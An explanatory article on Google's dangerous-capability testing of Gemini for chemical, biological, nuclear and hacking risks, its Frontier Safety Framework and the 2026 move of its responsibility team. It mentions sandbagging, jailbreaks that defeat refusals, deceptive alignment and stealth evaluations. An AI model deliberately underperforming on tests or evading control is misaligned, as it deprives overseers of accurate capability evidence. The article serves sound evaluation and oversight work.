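# How Google tests Gemini for chemical, biological and other dangerous capabilities after the 2026 move of its AI responsibility team

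## What dangerous-capability tests are for and who runs them at Google

Gemini is the family of large AI models behind Google's chatbot of the same name and many of its other products. Before a new Gemini model is generally released, Google's staff and outside specialists test whether it could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack. They also test for a few other abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at hacking. Google itself decides, partly from the results, whether the model is fit to release, so it matters who runs the tests, how they work, and what changed in 2026 when a team of testers moved out of the laboratory that builds the models.

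In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move its AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Gemini, to Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. According to the Journal, the team has about 90 people, and its work includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) testing. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gives early September as the date, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* traces the Journal's story to an internal email and message-board discussions.

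### What the tests measure

Google DeepMind calls its most powerful foundation models "frontier models". Foundation models are large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many uses. Engineers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and a test result strictly applies only to the checkpoint tested. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), testers ran the full set of CBRN evaluations on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and did only limited extra testing on the final one. The safety finding therefore also depended on the judgement that the final version was not materially more capable than the earlier one.

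These tests measure what a model is capable of, which can differ from how it ordinarily behaves. Suppose a school builds a homework helper on a language model and instructs it never to give arithmetic answers. A pupil types 4,832 ÷ 16 and gets a hint about long division. The pupil then asks how many rows of 16 chairs it takes to seat 4,832 people, and the helper answers 302. The first refusal came from the helper's instructions, so it was no evidence that the underlying model could not divide.

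A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a model could do if its safeguards failed. A model that can work out how to make a nerve agent may normally refuse to help, but users find wordings, called jailbreaks, that get round such refusals. Theft is another concern. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's published rules for severe risks from its most capable models, points out that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers set by training, may be able to remove the safeguards altogether.

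Testers use prompting, tools and extra computation to bring out the most a model can do, a practice called elicitation. Google DeepMind aims to test models with the added software and computing power that outsiders are likely to build around them. In its hacking tests, it gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Weak elicitation can make a model seem safer than it is, since a low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. A model might also deliberately underperform because it has detected signs of a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging in every risk area and found no examples in Gemini 3 Pro.

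Testers care about uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model over what they could do without it. Even a well-elicited answer may provide little uplift. If a model accurately repeats a chemistry textbook, for example, it only saves the reader some time. Uplift also depends on who is asking, because specialists and beginners need different help. For CBRN, Google DeepMind bases its main threshold on how much a model helps people with low to medium resources, rather than state weapons programmes, compared with a world without generative AI.

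That threshold is one critical capability level, a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A lower alert threshold is meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. Google can still release a model that reaches the critical level, but only if it shows that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Safeguards can include training the model to refuse, monitoring use, closing accounts, verifying users' identities and guarding the weights against theft.

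### Four kinds of test

Google DeepMind's job listing *Nuclear Engineer (2 year Fixed Term Contract)* compares the work to writing exams for students, with models as the students. In multiple-choice tests, software puts hundreds of questions to the model and marks the answers. Some of the question sets come from outside Google, including LAB-Bench, which covers biology research tasks, and the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory protocols. A model's answers vary from run to run, and it may favour an option because of its position in the list, so Google DeepMind asks each question several times and shuffles the options.

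A low score on such an exam is mildly reassuring, because a model would need this knowledge to help an attacker. A high score shows that the model has something necessary for causing harm, but Google DeepMind states explicitly that it is not sufficient. These exams therefore become less useful as models improve, because once every new model scores well, the score no longer separates dangerous models from merely knowledgeable ones.

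Open-ended questions require the model to compose its own answer instead of choosing from a list. Specialists write them around particular threats, varying the attacker's profile, resources, equipment and intended harm. Some come as a fixed series of turns. Reviewers then judge whether the answer is scientifically accurate, whether it adds anything to what is already on the web, and whether it is detailed enough to act on. This format is closer to what a user would see, but testers using a fixed script cannot follow up on a promising reply as a determined person would, and nobody tries to carry out what the answer describes. Google DeepMind therefore treats the results as indirect evidence of uplift.

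In expert red teaming, a specialist plays the attacker and can change approach mid-conversation. Google DeepMind has experts design a detailed scenario and break it into stages. For each stage there is a short summary of what the internet alone would provide, and the expert tries to get something better from the model. An impressive answer at one stage matters little if the attacker would be stuck at the next, and testing each stage shows whether that would happen. The sessions may overstate what a beginner could get, because someone with a doctorate in chemistry, for example, knows what to ask and notices when a reply is wrong. They may also miss routes that nobody on the team thought of.

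"Red teaming" also has a looser meaning. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes it as unstructured adversarial testing for unexpected risks, and says the company's Content Adversarial Red Team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025, in areas including child safety and content safety. That figure does not measure how much weapons testing Google did.

Of these methods, only trials with human participants measure uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, set them the same tasks and compare the results. In biology the tasks have to take place in a real "wet" laboratory, because much of the skill lies in handling materials and is hard to write down. Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that benchmarks leave out how people actually use a model, including whether a beginner can draw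 out expert-level help and apply it over a long task. They note that earlier hands-on studies were rare and either had at most ten participants or were short. In their own trial of 153 novices, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

That is better evidence than any exam score, but a trial of this size can miss a modest effect, and it is slow enough that models change while it runs. When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, the available laboratory trial was one that Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group, had run with several models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results were still preliminary, but Google DeepMind considered them, calling model evaluations "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm".

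No formula combines the four. Google DeepMind describes the outcome for CBRN as a "holistic, expert-led decision" on whether the testers can rule out added harm on a severe scale. Two competent groups could read the same exam scores, marked answers and red-team notes and disagree about whether a model is near the threshold. This is the main reason it matters who interprets the results and whom they report to.

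### Who does what

Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models and publishes the Frontier Safety Framework. Koray Kavukcuoglu has led Google DeepMind since August 2026, when Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced the change. According to Google, in February 2026, before the AI responsibility team moved, a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind approved model releases. Under that arrangement, the people who run the tests inform the release decision but don't necessarily make it.

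Helen King leads the AI responsibility team, the group of about 90 people that moved. Richardson and King's *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026) gives her title as Vice President, Responsibility, at Google DeepMind. She and two co-authors also wrote *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the Framework's third version. Besides weapons risks, her team studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Accounts of the Journal's story differ slightly on the weapons work. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) says the team runs CBRN testing on Google's models, while Blueprint for Free Speech lists such testing among the team's responsibilities. Neither account establishes that the team does all of Google's CBRN testing.

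Google DeepMind's *Chemist* listing is for a job in a team called Responsible Development & Innovation, or ReDI. The chemist designs and runs evaluations on chemical warfare agents, then briefs executives before "Go/No-Go" decisions on release. The nuclear engineer's post is also in ReDI. ReDI was probably part of the AI responsibility team, or another name for it, because the duties closely match those in press accounts of that team. Google's documents do not confirm this.

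Other teams at Google DeepMind work on the same dangers. A frontier safety mitigations group builds defences against the misuse of Gemini, and Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* names CBRN among its critical domains. Another version of that listing includes building evaluations and red teaming in the engineers' work, so more than one team had testing skill in this area. Google DeepMind also had its cybersecurity team check outside testers' hacking results against its own. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes two senior bodies that sat above such teams before the move. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by King and the chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, reviewed research and projects against Google's AI Principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from much more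 powerful future systems.

Global Affairs handles more than lobbying and public policy. In January 2024, WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that the division also housed Trust and Safety, the team that fights abuse of Google's services. A few months later, Google's *Building for our AI future* named Trust and Safety as a place where the company was investing more in AI testing. If Trust and Safety was still there in 2026, the AI responsibility team joined a division that already had people testing AI products. Those people may not have had any experience with weapons risks, since fighting abuse of a service is a different job from judging a route to a nerve agent.

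Google does not publish a full chart of who runs which test. In the Framework's one-paragraph governance section, Google DeepMind says it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" but names no team. Elsewhere, the Framework gives "the appropriate governance function" the power to accept a model's remaining risk, without identifying that function. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section thin, which seems fair. When the AI responsibility team moved, outsiders could not work out from any published document which tests would move with it.

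## Before 2026: where Google placed its AI responsibility teams

Google reorganised its responsible-AI staff at least four times between 2021 and 2024. Some worked in research, near the people who build models, and others in corporate offices that deal with compliance or with abuse of Google's services. The reasons executives gave changed over time, and included centralising control over reviews and keeping staff close to the models. DeepMind has a separate history, because its founders wanted some protection from Google.

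### DeepMind's bids for separate oversight

DeepMind began in 2010 as an independent company. Google bought it in 2014, offering money and computing power. 9to5Google, citing a profile in The Economist's *1843* magazine, reports that co-founder Demis Hassabis and his colleagues negotiated strict independence as part of the sale, including an arrangement to restrain Google. Google also promised an ethics board.

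DeepMind's managers later asked for more independence from Google, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which draws on a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the managers' proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. Either could have put some power over the laboratory's work outside Google. For example, a non-profit has no shareholders to pay, so its directors can turn down a profitable release more easily than the managers of a commercial division can.

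An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. Such a board can be independent of the engineers whose models it reviews, but hardly of Google, which employs most of its members and stands to gain from a release.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, an AI team in Google Research, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis announced the merger to employees in *Announcing Google DeepMind*. The company said it wanted to speed up its progress and develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly". Google DeepMind went on to build Gemini, so its internal reviewers had to judge models intended for Google's main products as well as research projects.

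### Researchers and reviewers elsewhere in Google

Outside DeepMind, Google had two main groups working on responsible AI. One researched subjects such as unfair bias, and the other reviewed projects before launch. Marian Croak, vice president of Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, led the researchers, and Jen Gennai, director of Responsible Innovation, led the reviewers (Croak and Gennai, 2023, *Responsible AI*). In January 2023 they jointly introduced Google's annual account of the work.

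Google formed Croak's group in February 2021 by bringing several responsible-AI teams together. The purpose was to centralise the work, according to *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021). Around that time, the AI ethics team lost both its leaders within a few months. Google fired Margaret Mitchell. Timnit Gebru said Google had fired her too, while the company said she had resigned.

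That May, Croak announced a plan to double the ethics research group to 200 people and increase its funding, without giving a timeline. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022) reported that, a year later, former members said they had seen little progress. Former employees may not know the latest headcount, but Google offered few details that could have settled the matter.

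Gennai's group, the Responsible Innovation team (RESIN), grew out of the AI Principles that Google published in 2018. The Principles set out aims for the company's AI work and listed uses it would not pursue. To apply the Principles, Google created a formal review structure with three core groups. According to 9to5Google, the responsible innovation team handled daily operations and initial assessments. Its members included social scientists, ethicists and human rights specialists.

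In 2022 Google expanded RESIN and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gave the reason as "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". A central office can apply one standard to Search, YouTube and advertising more easily than separate reviewers for each product could. Some parts of the company, including Google Cloud, also kept specialised reviews.

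Product teams applied to RESIN for a review. Reviewers estimated a project's risk from how bad a harm would be, how likely it was and how often it might happen. They first assessed the risk without any safeguards, then matched safeguards to it. They also weighed the harm of not launching, such as withholding a medical tool that might help specialists diagnose disease. They could approve a project, approve it with recommendations or ask for a broader rework. Google reported hundreds of reviews in 2022 and said most led to approval if the product team adopted the reviewers' suggestions. LaMDA, an early chatbot model, went through eleven reviews.

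Google's account of Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, shows how such a review could go. Reviewers worried about deepfakes and violent or pornographic images of people, so Google at first blocked Imagen from depicting people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried it were disappointed, especially because competitors' models could depict people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and checked whether existing software could recognise and block the photorealistic ones. The software worked well enough that they allowed pictures of people as long as the faces were not photorealistic.

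Google still did not release Imagen to the public that year, partly because the model favoured lighter skin and repeated gender stereotypes. Reviews could evidently delay a product even though RESIN was part of a corporate office. But the evidence for relaxing the ban came from researchers who could experiment with the model, and the reviewers would have struggled to judge the new rule without them.

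Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as in 2022. Most concerned generative AI in products. By then the company was also willing to consider photorealistic images of people. Reviewers weighed the danger of deepfakes against the benefit to small businesses that need images, and agreed to release the technology with strict testing and filters. Better safeguards, commercial pressure or both may explain the change.

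Little of this work resembled the tests Google now runs to see whether Gemini could help someone make weapons. The AI Principles of the time ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. A general chatbot meets that standard because it isn't built to injure people, but it might still help someone make a nerve agent. Google did report in 2023 that it had begun to study large models' hacking abilities and had joined the UK's Biosecurity Leadership Council, an outside forum on biological risks, but it did not name the team responsible.

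Google was already folding reviews into enterprise risk management, its general system for tracking risks to the company, and spreading RESIN's work across more departments. It cited scale and the need to comply with new laws and standards.

In January 2024 Google split up RESIN. Gennai left suddenly, and about 90% of the team moved to Trust and Safety, within Global Affairs. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that employees questioned whether the company could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly. Their concern does not show that the reviews became weaker, though it is understandable after a team loses its founder. The split also did not move the reviewers away from the people building models, since RESIN had already been in a corporate office.

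### April 2024: closer to the models

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the next change in an April 2024 note to employees, which Google published. The Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". These teams probably included much of Croak's group, which was part of Google Research, though Pichai did not name it.

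He added that Google had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into Trust and Safety. These almost certainly included RESIN. Pichai said both changes would make responsibilities clearer and improve the flow of information between models, products and users.

Pichai did not explain how being closer to the models would help the researchers, but it has several clear advantages. Testers inside the laboratory can try a model during training, quickly find out which version the company plans to release, and ask the model's developers how to get the best performance from it. They can also report a problem while there is still time to retrain the model, whereas a team that receives it shortly before launch may have to choose between delaying the release and adding a filter. Google made a similar argument about timing in 2022, when it said that early attention to risks saves engineers from reworking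 a product after launch.

If that reasoning is right, testers who work apart from the developers may learn of changes later, get less help and have fewer ways to fix what they find. Much depends on practical arrangements, however, because a team in another division could still have full access to unfinished models and daily contact with their developers, and a team in the laboratory could be ignored. Pichai did not say what the teams had been unable to do while they were in Google Research.

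The move also had a simpler reason. In the same note, Pichai transferred the remaining model-building teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind to concentrate the work that needs the most computing power. Had the Responsible AI teams stayed behind, they would have been in a division that no longer built such models. Their transfer therefore followed from a larger reorganisation, and it is weaker evidence of a general policy than it would seem from Pichai's phrase alone.

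Pichai did not mention that testers in the laboratory may find it harder to report that a model is not ready, because they share leaders and launch dates with the engineers. DeepMind's managers had been concerned instead with independence from Google as a whole, which moving a team between two divisions of Google does not provide in either direction.

The two transfers in Pichai's note fit a pattern in which a team's place depends on what it tests. Researchers who studied models went to the laboratory that built them, while reviewers who mostly examined products went to the group that deals with product misuse. Dangerous-capability evaluations test models, so under this pattern they would belong with the laboratory.

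### Helen King's team in 2024 and 2025

Google DeepMind already had its own responsibility staff when the teams from Google Research arrived. Helen King was its senior director of responsibility in August 2024, when Derek Robertson interviewed her for a newsletter and described her as one of Google's top decision-makers on AI risk and governance (Robertson, 2024, *5 questions for Google DeepMind's Helen King*).

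Much of the conversation was about testing. King said the field still had a long way to go in learning to evaluate its own systems. She also wanted people to agree on the meaning of "red teaming", which still has more than one meaning in Google's own documents.

King was asked for an underrated idea and named bringing together people from fields that do not usually work together. Testing AI models for weapons risks depends on this, because few AI engineers can tell whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, and few chemists know how to get the most out of a model. Google DeepMind's later job listings for a chemist and a nuclear engineer fit this approach. King also talked about how AI might influence human decisions, which is close to her team's research on how people interact with chatbots.

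Over the next year and a half she rose in the company, and by February 2026 she was a vice president. As co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council, which Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* calls "longstanding", she could bring her team's concerns directly to senior reviewers.

The team's own growth is harder to trace. The figure of about 90 people dates from August 2026, just before the team moved to Global Affairs. Some of those people may have come from the Google Research teams that joined Google DeepMind in 2024, but Pichai did not say whom those teams would report to there.

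## 2024 to September 2025: the first frameworks and the first published results

Google tested Gemini for knowledge of weapons before it had published any rules on what to do with the results. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with people assessing the answers. For chemistry, Google used more than 360 closed-ended questions about chemical hazards, without human raters. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm, but it had not yet published a level of ability that would have changed that conclusion.

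In March 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a paper with new tests for dangerous capabilities in frontier models. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explains that the tests concentrated on autonomous agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions with software tools. The researchers tried the tests on Google's most advanced models at the time. The hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated server and find hidden information. According to the *Gemini* report, the strongest of the first Gemini models solved various entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with longer exploration and planning. Dragan and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that existing models could not yet pose the severe risks they had in mind.

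Phuong's team also looked for ways to measure how close a model came to completing a task it failed. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model gets zero whether it was one step short or nowhere near, so the score provides no warning that a model is close to succeeding. A team of expert forecasters also predicted future capabilities. Google DeepMind's later reports relied on a simpler tool, the alert threshold.

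### Three versions of the Framework

The Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 turned this research into a procedure. Researchers would define critical capability levels, the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. Testers would check frontier models often enough to notice when one was approaching such a level. When a model passed an early warning test, the company would carry out a plan to protect it, mainly against theft of its weights and misuse after release. Dragan and colleagues called the Framework exploratory and aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025.

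Google DeepMind replaced this version in February 2025 and again in September.

| | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research | CBRN, cybersecurity, AI research, deceptive alignment | CBRN, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment (exploratory) |
| Who gets help, in the CBRN level | No CBRN level, only biosecurity | People with low resources | People with low to medium resources |
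| Result that counts | | Substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Safeguards | Graded levels of security and deployment safeguards | Safety case before general availability | Safety case before any external deployment |

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind widened the biosecurity area to cover all CBRN weapons. A model reached the critical level if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", substantially raising that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. Version 2.0 also dropped autonomy as a separate area and moved most of its subject matter to a section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

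Google DeepMind rewrote the CBRN level in version 3.0. A model now reached the level if it gave people with low to medium resources enough help, in a set of attack scenarios, to increase the harm that Google DeepMind would expect at a "severe scale". Flynn and colleagues describe the new definitions as sharper, and they are sharper in that testers can compare a model with particular scenarios instead of with dual-use science in general. But expected harm also depends on how many people would try an attack and how often they would succeed, so a model could make an attack much easier and still add little expected harm if hardly anyone would attempt it. Google DeepMind put no number on "severe scale" and did not publish the scenarios, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a given model would reach the new level sooner than the old one.

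Google DeepMind introduced the safety case in version 2.0. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that safeguards have reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. A governance body had to approve it before "general availability", which the company defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. A release labelled experimental could fall outside that definition. Version 3.0 closed this gap by covering external deployments in general, and required a risk assessment for the first external deployment of any new frontier model.

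Other changes in version 3.0 gave Google DeepMind more discretion. It could now take other companies' models into account in a safety case, on the reasoning that one more release adds little risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. That may well be true of any single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Version 2.0 had said that a response to an alert might include pausing deployment or further development. The corresponding passage in version 3.0 omits this, although Google DeepMind still commits not to deploy models that pose unacceptable risk.

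Both versions recommend fairly modest protection for the weights of a model at the CBRN level. The recommended protection is the second level on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be skilled thieves. But those people could still get the weights if a more capable group stole and leaked them, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging.

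Helen King co-wrote the posts on the first and third versions of the framework, and Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists her among the leaders of the second. In the same post, the company thanks Kent Walker, then president of Global Affairs, for his contribution. It does not say what he contributed, but he evidently had some part in the rules, and he headed the division that King's team joined in 2026. When her team moved, version 3.1 was in force, with tracked capability levels that Google DeepMind had added to catch significant risks below the critical levels.

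### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, when version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework applied. The test results appear in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, and in the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which covers later versions of the model up to June. A model card is a short public document on a model's abilities, limits and safety results.

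For the multiple-choice tests, Google DeepMind used an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, three parts of LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers weapons-related knowledge. Testers ran each set 100 times and averaged the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored Google's best earlier model on every set by a statistically significant margin.

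Specialists also judged its answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The questions ranged from beginner level to a level that would take a doctorate and years of experience. The answers were often detailed and accurate, and some were potentially usable. Google DeepMind still decided the model had not reached the critical level, because it did not "consistently or completely" get an attacker through the key bottleneck stages, the difficult steps an attack depends on.

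Google DeepMind found some uplift. The model gathered scattered procedures and filled in gaps, which gave users a little more help than a web search would. The company added that users could already have got many of the same ideas from Gemini 2.0. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the baseline for the critical level is having no generative AI, not having an earlier Gemini model.

Chemistry was still the least thoroughly tested area. Google DeepMind's own testers asked no open-ended questions about chemical weapons and left that work to outside groups. One group had experts in biology, chemistry and logistics play attackers with a mission and limited time and resources. The experts used the model to build a plan, which graders marked for scientific and practical feasibility. The group found that the model gave detailed and often accurate information in some scenarios, but that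 the steps were too broad for an attacker to follow. Another group reached a similar view on radiological and nuclear risks but did not measure uplift.

The outside testers had several weeks with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 6 May, but did not test the final model. Like customers of Google's developer service, they could turn down the safety filters. Google DeepMind paid them, and they chose their own methods and wrote their own reports. The company's own experts then rated the severity of the outputs and noted whether any crossed a critical level, so the judgement against the Framework remained with Google DeepMind.

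### Alerts below the critical level

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the one for CBRN. To reach the critical level for hacking, a model had to cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack to about a tenth or less. On a new benchmark of hacking skills, the June version solved 7 of 8 easy challenges, 14 of 28 medium ones and 6 of 12 hard ones. Google DeepMind thought the model failed too many of the hard challenges, which most resemble real attacks, to have reached the critical level, but that a revision within a few months might reach it. It responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

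An alert threshold has to be low enough to allow for progress between tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critical level corresponds to a score of 80, testers run an exam every six months, and models gain at most 10 points in that time. An alert at 70 then gives enough warning, because a model that scores 69 on one exam can reach at most 79 by the next. If progress doubles to 20 points, a model could go from 69 to 89 between exams, and the alert would come too late. In that case, the Framework lets Google DeepMind move the threshold or test more often.

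Setting alert thresholds involves judgement. Google DeepMind did not publish a numerical alert threshold for CBRN. For AI research, it set the threshold above human performance on the test, because the test consisted of short, self-contained tasks that AI was likely to master early. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions and did not trigger the alert.

Google's May card said that if a model was below the alert threshold, the company "can assume" that models built before the next regular tests would not reach the critical level. That inference depends on progress being reasonably smooth. The later *Gemini 2.5* report used more cautious wording, which turned out to be wise, and said such models were only "unlikely" to reach that level.

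### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

On 1 August 2025 Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Deep Think differed enough from Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google DeepMind ran the full evaluations again, and this time reported a CBRN alert.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) |
|---|---|---|
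| CBRN | No alert; critical level not reached | Alert; critical level undetermined |
| Autonomous hacking: easy, medium, hard | 74 of 76, 11 of 13, 1 of 13 | 73 of 76, 13 of 13, 3 of 13 |
| Hacking skills: easy, medium, hard | 7 of 8, 14 of 28, 6 of 12 | 6 of 8, 17 of 28, 4 of 12 |
| Awareness of its own situation | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Acting by stealth | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4, leaving out one that earlier models solved |

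The two columns are not perfectly comparable. For example, testers had made some of the hacking-skills challenges harder in the meantime, so the fall from six to four hard challenges solved does not show that Deep Think was worse at hacking.

Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on all the CBRN multiple-choice sets. Its answers in the open-ended tests were more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but again it did not consistently get through every bottleneck. Expert red teaming had more influence on the conclusion. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific scenarios that covered everything an attacker with few resources would need. Google DeepMind then asked them how much the model increased the chance of a successful attack and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they thought the model provided substantial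 uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

This was a survey of expert opinion and did not measure what a beginner could do with the model. It also differed from the tests Google DeepMind had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company wrote that its evolving methods had made it better at spotting uplift. Some of the change between June and August may therefore reflect closer examination instead of a more dangerous model. It is impossible to say how much without the same red-team exercise on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

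Outside testers had only interim results. They found that Deep Think gave some specific, usable technical help and also made errors that a user would need expertise to notice. Google DeepMind did not say that the model had reached the critical level, but could not rule it out. The company had described its alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels, but when Deep Think set off the first CBRN alert, there was no assurance that it was still below the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off no CBRN alert only weeks earlier. However, the Framework's separate provision for testing after unusual jumps in ability did work, because it was the reason testers examined Deep Think before launch.

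Google released the model with the precautions that the critical level would have required. It trained and configured the system to withhold dangerous help and limited how fast people could use it. Software flagged suspicious use for human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, and Google could disable abusive accounts. Red teams tried to get past the safeguards with jailbreaks. Google DeepMind put this evidence into an internal safety case, which the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. The company did not publish the safety case, so outsiders know which safeguards it relied on but not how well they worked.

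### The late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared this with Google's earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it could responsibly disclose them. It accepted a similar code from the G7 that October. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments and any part that governments and other outsiders played in them.

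Google DeepMind told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the next day that the release was experimental and that a model card would follow at the production launch. But days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

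The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, lists Framework tests among the evaluations but gives no CBRN results. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, who called the documentation "meager". He suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its tests. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller report once per model family. Bankston thought reporting once per family might leave out specialised versions, which can behave quite differently from the model they come from.

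Google published the dangerous-capability results on 28 April, nearly five weeks after release. They don't settle whether Bankston was right. In the updated card, Google says its tests of Gemini 2.0 had already made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Version 2.0 of the Framework called for regular testing, with extra tests after exceptional jumps in ability, but did not require a full new round of tests before every release. Google could therefore have followed the Framework even if it had run some of the tests after launch.

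In August, sixty British parliamentarians took up the matter in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a fixed timetable for safety reports and name all outside testers. Google DeepMind replied that it was honouring its commitments, and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had checked its models. It told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers.

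None of the pledges that Nolan and Kahn quote sets a deadline, so Google had some basis for denying a breach. The practical objection is stronger, because for almost five weeks people used a model that Google called its most capable while outsiders had no results they could use to question the company's view that it was safe. Version 3.0 of the Framework appeared less than a month after the letter, and its rule on first external deployment is close to the definition the parliamentarians wanted. But Version 3.0 sets no timetable for publishing results, and there is no evidence that the letter prompted the change. That November, Google DeepMind published a separate Framework report for Gemini 3 Pro.

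### Missing methods

Even the fuller reports left out much of what a specialist would need to assess the tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro with OpenAI's on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4. They used STREAM, a standard they had helped to write for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. Its 28 criteria cover matters such as how testers built and graded a test, how they elicited the model's best performance, and what they compared the scores with. For each test, the analysts marked every applicable criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

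Gemini 2.5 Pro's report did worst. Its best-documented tests fully or partially satisfied 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the best-documented in the Claude report. OpenAI's report satisfied 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. But Google DeepMind was the only one of the three companies to give labelled confidence intervals for its virology scores.

The most telling omission was a human baseline. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, which shows progress but is little help in judging danger. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. The virology comparison favours Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test, in which they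 had to find every correct answer.

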